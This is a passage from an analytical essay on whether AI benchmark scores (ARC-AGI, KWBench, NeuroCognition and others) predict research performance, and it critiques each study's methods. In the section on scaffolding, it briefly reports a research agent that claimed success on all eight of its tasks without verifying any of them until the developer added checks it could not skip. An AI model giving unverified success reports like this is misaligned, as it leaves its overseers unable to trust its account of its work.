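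Research may be a job of this kind. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) mentions a trial in which agents did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress.

### Four scales instead of one

Researchers have only begun to measure ability profiles systematically, as *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes. One attempt is a 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that adds nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts. A single scale can't fit both people and models, because most people score close to 100% on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite.

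The extended index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. The predicted score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{bk}\theta_k \,-\, d_b\right)}}$$

where $c_b$ is the score from guessing, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on ability $k$, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

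| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
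| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has tested current models |

The science result is less impressive than it looks. On a set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 80.9% and people with doctorates in the field scored 43.3%. Every model on this scale since 2023 is above the human baselines. The index's developers think these benchmarks mainly reward broad recall across a whole field, while a chemist needs to know only part of the field.

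The index is also based on only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker, and SWE-bench Pro has the faults OpenAI's audit found. In four of ten runs, the calculation settled on a second solution, in which the best models are still worse than average people at abstract puzzles. To get stable results, the developers had to assume that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. The index therefore can't test whether people's abilities rise together, because it partly assumes they do.

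A more basic limitation for forecasting research is that the formula adds the abilities together. On a benchmark that depends equally on two abilities, a test-taker with levels of 3 and −1 gets the same score as one with 1 and 1, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. Performance on a job that needs both abilities is more like a product, where one value near zero pulls the whole result down. The developers tried a version that multiplies the abilities, but the calculation didn't converge.

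### Basic cognitive tasks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. All ten had loadings above 0.76 on that factor, so they largely measured the same thing. The researchers also introduced NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from three tests that psychologists give to people, to see whether more basic tasks would reveal weaknesses that the ten benchmarks miss.

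One of the three is Raven's matrices. Another tests spatial working memory. The candidate opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the share of moves that were avoidable errors. In the third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the candidate matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning.

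On the text versions, the best of ten models matched or exceeded people on all three tests. The models did worse with images. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, averaging 81%, compared with about 44% when the problems were given as strings of symbols. Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. On an easy image version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

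The researchers then checked whether the same conditions were hard for models and people. The median rank correlation between pairs of people was 0.79. GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the correlation for the other eight models was near zero or negative.

Across the ten models, the total NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, while the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. The models' ranking was therefore fairly consistent overall, even though most of them had trouble in different places from people. With so few models, and only 9 to 11 people in most baseline groups, the exact figures could easily change. The box and card tests also limited how much the models could write in each turn, which may have held some of them back.

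### Why human tests leave out the obvious

A question that nearly everyone answers correctly barely distinguishes between candidates. If a share $p$ of them get it right, the variance of their scores on it is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do. Test designers drop such questions, so the finished test provides almost no information about abilities that all the candidates have.

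Tests take some abilities for granted, which does no harm as long as the candidates are people. A doctoral student who passes a physics exam can usually also notice what the problem is, remember last week's results and feel suspicious when an experiment works too well. We can't infer from a model's exam score that it can do any of these things.

### Noticing what the problem is

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 tasks from professional work in which the obvious reading is wrong. In one, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found rises by 316%. The data also show that 67% of the bugs were found by the developer who wrote the faulty code. Every model praised the programme's success, and none noticed that it paid people to create bugs and then find them.

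Each task has five mandatory criteria, mostly about avoiding a predicted mistake, and a response that fails any of them scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks, even though Maloo used the best of three runs for each model. Responses that passed scored about 83% on average. When Opus 4.6 failed a task, its report was competent but answered the wrong question, and it still met around 60% of the criteria for thoroughness.

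The low pass rate comes partly from the scoring rule. A model that met each mandatory criterion 77% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five in only 27% of tasks. Good professionals might also miss one criterion in five. Maloo acknowledges that there is no human baseline, so we can't conclude from the results that the models are uneven relative to people. He reports that models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly. But he didn't repeat the tasks with a hint, so we can't tell whether the models failed to recognise the problems or couldn't have solved them anyway.

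### Remembering results and doubting them

A researcher remembers last week's failed experiment, but a language model starts each session without a record of earlier ones unless software supplies it. In the NeuroCognition box test, the models got a record of all their earlier moves. The same help raised people's average score from 0.90 to 0.98, because people mainly struggle to remember which boxes they have opened. Several models had this information but didn't use it well, and still scored near zero on the hard image version. Adding text to the images, however, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, so written laboratory notes may serve a model better than photographs.

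*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether models doubt false results. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into simulated projects in which a model chooses a topic, proposes a study, receives a result and then decides whether to repeat the study, explore something else or draw a conclusion. Some of the results are plausible but false. When Cui asked models outside the projects whether these false results were valid, many were right only about half the time. During the projects, the share of false results that a model immediately wanted to check could be even lower, and Cui concludes that long projects erode critical judgment.

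That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Repeating the study was one of three options, so a model choosing at random would pick it a third of the time, not half. The models also asked for repeats far less often after true results than after false ones, which suggests that they could partly tell the two apart. The five models date from 2025, and Cui didn't test neuroscientists, who might also believe a plausible false result.

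Suspicion is useful only if the researcher acts on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that research agents often correctly judged that a result was flawed but did nothing about it.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Reviewers of a research proposal also take for granted that its author has a realistic idea of what the project will involve. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined whether reviewers' opinions of proposals hold up once someone does the research. They took 43 proposals about language models from an earlier study, 19 by human experts and 24 by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assigned each proposal to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

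| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with significantly higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores also fell significantly more on each. They finished with lower averages than the human ideas, but those differences aren't significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

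Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One reviewer liked an AI proposal because native speakers of several languages would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human judges. Six AI proposals and none of the human ones needed this kind of change, though excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that few reviewers had considered at the proposal stage.

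Average scores for the novelty, excitement and effectiveness of the human ideas hardly changed after execution, so reviewers' first scores were about right for the group. Their first scores for the AI ideas were one to two points too high. This resembles a test with a different intercept for models, where the same score predicts a worse result for a model than for a person. Reviewers may still be unable to pick out the best human proposals, since scores before and after execution mostly correlated weakly. All the proposals were about prompting language models, and models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may plan more realistic projects.

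### Do the gaps matter if they close quickly?

Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone, and quotes the economist Alex Imas: "The valleys in the technology are closing." The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. If recent trends continue, the best models will match experts in fluid intelligence on the four-ability index by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027, though both dates are very uncertain.

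Progress may be slower in the abilities that research needs most. Metz notes that reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming but less well where good and bad are hard to define. One example is judging whether a surprising result deserves another week of work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) hypothesises a deeper reason for uneven abilities: some brain functions affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so models don't learn them from text and other records of behaviour.

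Even if every gap closed next year, we couldn't tell from a physics exam score. Someone would have to test the other abilities too, at least until there was enough evidence that models with high scores had become reliable at them.

### Filling the gaps from outside

Developers can hand some of a model's work to scaffolding, software that stores its notes, divides up tasks and checks its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks without having verified any of them. This stopped only after the developer added checks that the agent couldn't skip. Agents sometimes correct themselves too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents repaired a faulty pipeline, ran every record through it again and withdrew an earlier claim.

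But scaffolding works only if it provides what the model lacks. On NeuroCognition, hints about possible patterns made no significant difference on Raven's matrices, and automatic notes didn't significantly improve results on the box test. AI checkers can also miss errors. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers altered some claims in agents' reports to make the results look better. In one case, they changed 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six AI auditors noticed, because the summary the auditors needed only pointed to another file containing the true value.

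Models have different strengths, so combining them looks promising. Between them, the two best models on KWBench passed 82 tasks, but both passed only 26 of these. The best eight together covered 50.7% of the benchmark. But reaching that figure would require knowing in advance which model to use for each task, or recognising the right answer among eight confident reports, which is close to the ability the benchmark tests.

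A human colleague may be the best remedy for now. Someone who is average on test 2 could make model C very useful by doing the work that depends on the ability the test measures. But people don't always notice when a model needs help, as the consultants' results on some tasks show. A laboratory that plans to pair a researcher with a model would learn more by testing them together on a real project than by adding the model's exam score to the researcher's experience.

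## Accumulated skill and the efficiency of learning new skills

Two candidates can get the same exam score even if one of them needed a thousand times as much practice. This difference matters in research because nobody can practise for a new problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by the skills it already has. He also introduced the first of the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure this efficiency.

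### Why a skill score can mislead

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves using rules its programmers had written. In the 1970s many people had thought that chess required the full range of human reasoning, since human players plan, learn and study. Deep Blue could play only chess, and building it taught researchers little about human thinking.

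Chollet's argument has four steps.

1. People become good at chess by using general abilities, so a person's skill at chess is evidence of those abilities.

2. Developers can give a machine the same skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did.

3. Developers can also give it the skill by adding training data. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. In the extreme case, a program could store a huge table of situations with the right action for each, then look up the closest match.

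4. Neither method has to make the machine any better at handling unfamiliar situations. Within days of OpenAI Five's public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. A skill score is therefore evidence of intelligence only if we hold built-in knowledge and experience fixed and use tasks that are new to the machine and its developers.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because training on more data can also bring wider abilities. In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks were much like the lookup table, but today's models solve too many new puzzles for that to be a good description. Even so, his argument requires only that we can't tell from a high score whether more data brought wider abilities.

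### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough, and everything a learner knows or finds out counts only as far as it helps to write that program. With slightly simplified notation, his formula for the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

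- The average is over all the tasks $T$ in the scope, which is the range of tasks we care about.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, a sequence of training experiences that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
- $G_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting knowledge supplies.
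- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system starts with.
- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution.

Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 100 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.1. Each training example offers 100 bits of relevant information. The fast learner absorbs all of it and needs 4 examples, so $E$ is 0.4. The slow learner absorbs a tenth of it and needs 40 examples. Its $E$ is 4, because information that it failed to absorb counts again when it comes up in the next example. Both learners must work out the remaining 500 bits by generalising, so $G$ is 0.5. If we set the value and skill terms to 1 and both learners always succeed, then

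$$I_{\text{fast}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1+0.4} = 1 \qquad\qquad I_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1+4} \approx 0.12$$

The two would do equally well on an exam, but the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent by this definition. A machine whose programmers had built in all 1,000 bits would also pass, but it would have nothing left to generalise, so its $G$ and its intelligence on this task would be zero.

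Only relevant information counts. A language model's knowledge of poetry wouldn't lower its result on a physics task, but its physics textbooks would.

Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet suggests a more practical comparison, in which two systems with similar starting knowledge learn the same tasks to a level both can reach. The one that needs less experience counts as more intelligent. A student and a language model taking a physics exam don't meet these conditions, because they start with very different knowledge and we see only their final skill.

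*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. For predicting research performance, the definition matters less than whether efficient learners do better research.

### Puzzles with a few examples

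The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. In one puzzle, each example has an input grid with a red shape and a blue shape, and an output grid in which the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver then has three attempts to draw the output for a new input grid, with every cell right.

The test controls the terms in the formula only roughly. To limit priors, Chollet built the puzzles from ideas that people seem to be born with or learn very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and left out words and cultural symbols. To limit experience, he gave about three examples for each puzzle. He also made every puzzle different and kept 200 of them private, so that solvers would have to generalise. But he couldn't control what a system had learned before the test.

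ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles require more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and which objects are dangerous. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

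On the first two tests, the solver receives all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to gather it, and each action provides a little more. The number of actions a player needs is therefore a rough measure of experience, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as learning efficiency. If people typically need $h$ actions to complete a level and a model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

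$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that uses twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first two as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores only 3/15, or 20%. A score of 0.5% on the whole test therefore doesn't mean that a model made progress in only one game out of 200.

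The score counts only moves in the game, so the comparison also leaves out thinking and everything a model learned before it started to play.

### How quickly scores rose

In May 2025, the best score for a language model on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

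Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later records of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9%, but with different software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two such setups, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings, including these four, with costs rounded to the nearest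 $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 62.7% figure is the one to compare with other models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

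### What produced the gains

**More computation.** According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so computation during the test matters for the static puzzles. In the games, its effect depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the total cost by about a third, perhaps because a model that thinks longer before each move wastes fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort made little difference.

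People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, which gave it better memory, than with maximum effort in the Standard one. So a large part of its trouble in the Standard harness came from losing track of its earlier reasoning, not from an inability to work out the games.

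The same was probably true of earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, not three times as in the title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepts such settings if all the company's customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

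He rejects software built specifically for the test, because its developer has already solved part of the problem. In early trials, researchers wrote a harness with three of the public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In the formula's terms, the researchers had added priors that suited only some games.

Developers can target ARC-style puzzles in training by generating millions of them, having a model solve them, checking the solutions automatically and training the model on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned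 neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had processed ARC material, which has been public since 2019, but not how much that raised its score.

The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of training harder but not impossible. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the pattern can't prove that such training happened. The ARC Prize team credits better reasoning instead. Both could be true, since practice on many varied games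 might improve a model's reasoning about games in general but not about everything else.

The best evidence that models now learn efficiently is how few actions Astra takes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize counted only people who completed the level, so slower players who gave up don't skew the comparison in Astra's favor. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve.

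But fewer actions don't necessarily mean more efficient learning by Chollet's definition. In the example above, the fast learner has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4. A model with half that experience, 0.2, and priors of 0.3 would have the same intelligence of 1. We can count Astra's actions, but we don't know how much of each game's solution it already had from its training.

### Do models learn less efficiently than people?

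Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

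People may owe some of their learning efficiency to evolution. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision, which Chollet would count as a prior. Sutskever argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

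Sutskever offers no measurements, but some of Chollet's figures are consistent with his view. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play equal about 394 million hours, roughly 39,000 times as much practice as Sutskever's first student had. However, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from scratch, while a language model starts a new game with a great deal of general knowledge.

Researchers can also measure how much a network learns from a small amount of data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small network for an hour and a half, only on about 1,000 ARC puzzles. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. This suggests that neural networks don't always need enormous amounts of data, though it is one person's result on one kind of puzzle. Built-in knowledge can also replace some of the data. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition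 is Pattern-Matching* reports that a program with no neural network, only search and hand-written pattern-matchers, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Astra's results in the games and Sutskever's claim are mostly about different kinds of learning, so they conflict less than they seem to. Sutskever is talking mainly about training, which changes the connections in a model's network and takes far more data than a person ever gets. Astra's connections don't change while it plays. It records what it learns about a game in its notes and reasoning, and in the Standard harness those notes included a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. A model could therefore need a huge amount of training and still adapt quickly afterwards.

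Patel also notes that reinforcement learning usually needs a score for every attempt, whereas a senior researcher can teach a student by showing them code and talking through ideas. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model could learn from a supervisor in this way.

### What learning efficiency is worth in research

A research group that can run only 30 animal experiments needs someone who can learn from 30 results. If a fast learner needs 20 results to find the pattern and a slow learner needs 200, only the fast learner will find it. Running 500 copies of the slow learner wouldn't help, because they would all have the same 30 results. In mathematics or programming, where a computer can check thousands of attempts, slow learning is less of a handicap.

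Much research relies on established methods, though, and a model can use the methods it knows even if it learned them inefficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models can automate work, including some new scientific discoveries, wherever they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check results. As of April 2026, it still considered discoveries that change a whole field well out of reach.

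OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a low score on this test doesn't mean a model can't do original research, at least in a subject with exact proofs. But this is OpenAI's account of its own model, and the low score was partly due to the harness.

Inefficient learning also matters less when the learner can be copied. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a laboratory's methods, and a model needs the equivalent of 100,000 hours. Training 500 people takes 500,000 hours, but developers can train the model once and run 500 copies, which comes to 200 hours per copy. Although the model learns a hundred times less efficiently, it needs less training per worker once there are more than 100 copies. Patel also imagines copies that learn different jobs and then combine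 what they have learned, which people can't do.

None of this shows how well ARC-AGI scores predict research performance. In 2019 Chollet listed the lack of evidence on predictive validity among the test's weaknesses and proposed studying, once AI systems could solve the puzzles, how well scores translate into real usefulness. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers scores, costs and action counts but includes no research tasks. Chollet did expect a system that solved ARC as well as people do to be widely useful, partly because people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other cognitive tasks, but that correlation may not hold for models. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to earlier hopes for chess.

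## Predicting long agentic tasks from question benchmarks

Researchers can check directly how well models' scores on short questions predict their scores on agentic tasks. A good prediction would save money. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or nearly $600 for all 500 tasks, while an MMLU question costs less than a cent.

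### From a table of scores to a curve

The usual method is to compress each model's question scores into a few numbers, fit a curve from those numbers to the agentic score, and test the curve on models left out of the fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, starting with 77 publicly available base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way.

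Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming.

If $S_{m1}$, $S_{m2}$ and $S_{m3}$ are model $m$'s levels on the three components, and $p_m$ is its success rate on the agentic tasks, the curve is

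$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \alpha + \beta_1 S_{m1} + \beta_2 S_{m2} + \beta_3 S_{m3}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps the predicted rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose there is only one component, and models at level 1 complete 10% of the tasks while models at level 2 complete 25%. The odds have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. The curve triples them again at each further level, so it predicts 50% at level 3 and 75% at level 4. A straight line would predict 40% and 55%.

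For the last step, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They report that the prediction was precise and that programming ability mattered most.

Predicting a strong model from weak ones is a demanding test. But the models covered a huge range of training compute, and within each family the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Any two abilities that improve with scale would correlate across such a range, as in the example with two generations of models. The study also predates reasoning models such as o1.

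### Similar question scores, different agents

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *APTBench*. They wanted developers to be able to tell during pretraining how good an agent a model could become. For 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, they compared the base version's published scores on question benchmarks with the finished version's published scores on agentic benchmarks.

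The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5's base model scored below 80 on GSM8K, while the base models of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, but the finished versions of all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and missing scores left some comparisons with fewer models. Samples this small can't rule out a moderate positive correlation, though Qin and colleagues treat their high p-values as a sign of a weak one.

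They also noticed that most models' MMLU and GSM8K scores lay between 80 and 90, while SWE-bench Verified scores ran from about 20 to over 60. Long tasks can magnify small differences in accuracy. If a model takes each step correctly 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 12% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

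Base models can't yet carry out long tasks, so Qin and colleagues turned records of successful work by people and agents into nearly 6,000 questions. The model only has to choose an option or complete a short text, though often after processing a very long record or document. In one kind of question, the model sees the first steps of a software repair and chooses the next one. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions are very similar to that benchmark because they came from SWE-bench itself, but scores on a separate set about web research also correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores.

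This comparison probably makes the new questions look like better predictors than they are, because it leaves out at least four of the earlier models, whose developers had not released the base versions. One was Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. MMLU might also have looked like a better predictor without Qwen3-235B.

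### A hundred questions out of 44,238

Song and colleagues didn't use whole benchmarks as predictors. They had results for 14 models on 44,238 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, and for each of four agentic benchmarks they looked for the 100 questions that best predicted it. Their method works as follows:

1. Leave out one model.
2. Check how closely the other 13 models' results on each question follow their ranking on the agentic benchmark. Put the closest matches on one list. For a second list, also favour questions that contribute a lot to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
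3. Fit a regression from each list to the agentic scores. An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so repeat the calculation with 300 random resamples of the tasks to reduce the effect of luck.
4. Predict the left-out model's agentic score with a weighted average of the two regressions, then start again with a different model left out.

| Agentic benchmark | What the agent does | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
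|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by browsing and using tools | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software problems | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes software problems that include images | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose a bug | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation. This can happen when the models' scores are close together. If scores were spread evenly between 70 and 80, guessing 75 for every model would be off by only 2.5 points on average. In one of the study's comparison runs, a regression with a very heavy penalty had a rank correlation of 0.00 and an average error of 7.5 points across the four benchmarks. That is probably close to the error from guessing the same score for every model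 on a benchmark. The study's method roughly halves it.

Choosing among so many questions with so few models makes false matches almost certain. Suppose every question were a coin flip for each of the 13 models. There are $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possible patterns of right and wrong answers. In 12 of them, the best agents all answer correctly and the rest all fail, and in another 12 the best agents fail and the rest succeed. Song and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation, so both kinds would count. The expected number of questions that separate the models perfectly by luck is then

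$$44{,}238 \times \frac{24}{8{,}192} \approx 130$$

That is more than enough to fill a list of 100. Results on real questions aren't coin flips, but a perfect match among 13 models is weak evidence that a question is related to agentic ability.

Leaving out a model before choosing the questions is a good safeguard, because chance matches don't help predict a model that played no part in the selection. The study's comparison with lasso, a common form of regression that chooses questions and weights together, shows how much this matters. Lasso's average error rose from 0.5 points on the models in the fit to 5.7 points on the left-out models, and its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. The rank correlation for Song and colleagues' own method fell only from 0.91 to 0.81.

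The held-out results are still rough. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but with 14 models, a rank correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without the resampling in step 3, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified was 0.39. Song and colleagues also tuned several settings by held-out validation, and if they used the same 14 models for the tuning and the final test, the published figures are a little too good.

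The chosen questions are also a poor guide to which abilities agents need. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 63 came from two benchmarks about images, although SWE-bench Verified tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate leading models well, while most of the models can already handle the coding questions. But skill with images could also be a marker for something else, such as how much a company spends on training. It would then predict well among these 14 models but fail for an excellent coding agent trained without images.

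### How both results can be true

The range of models explains much of the difference between Ruan and colleagues' result and Qin and colleagues'. If the correlation in a wide group is $r$, and a narrower group has only a share $u$ of the spread in question scores, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

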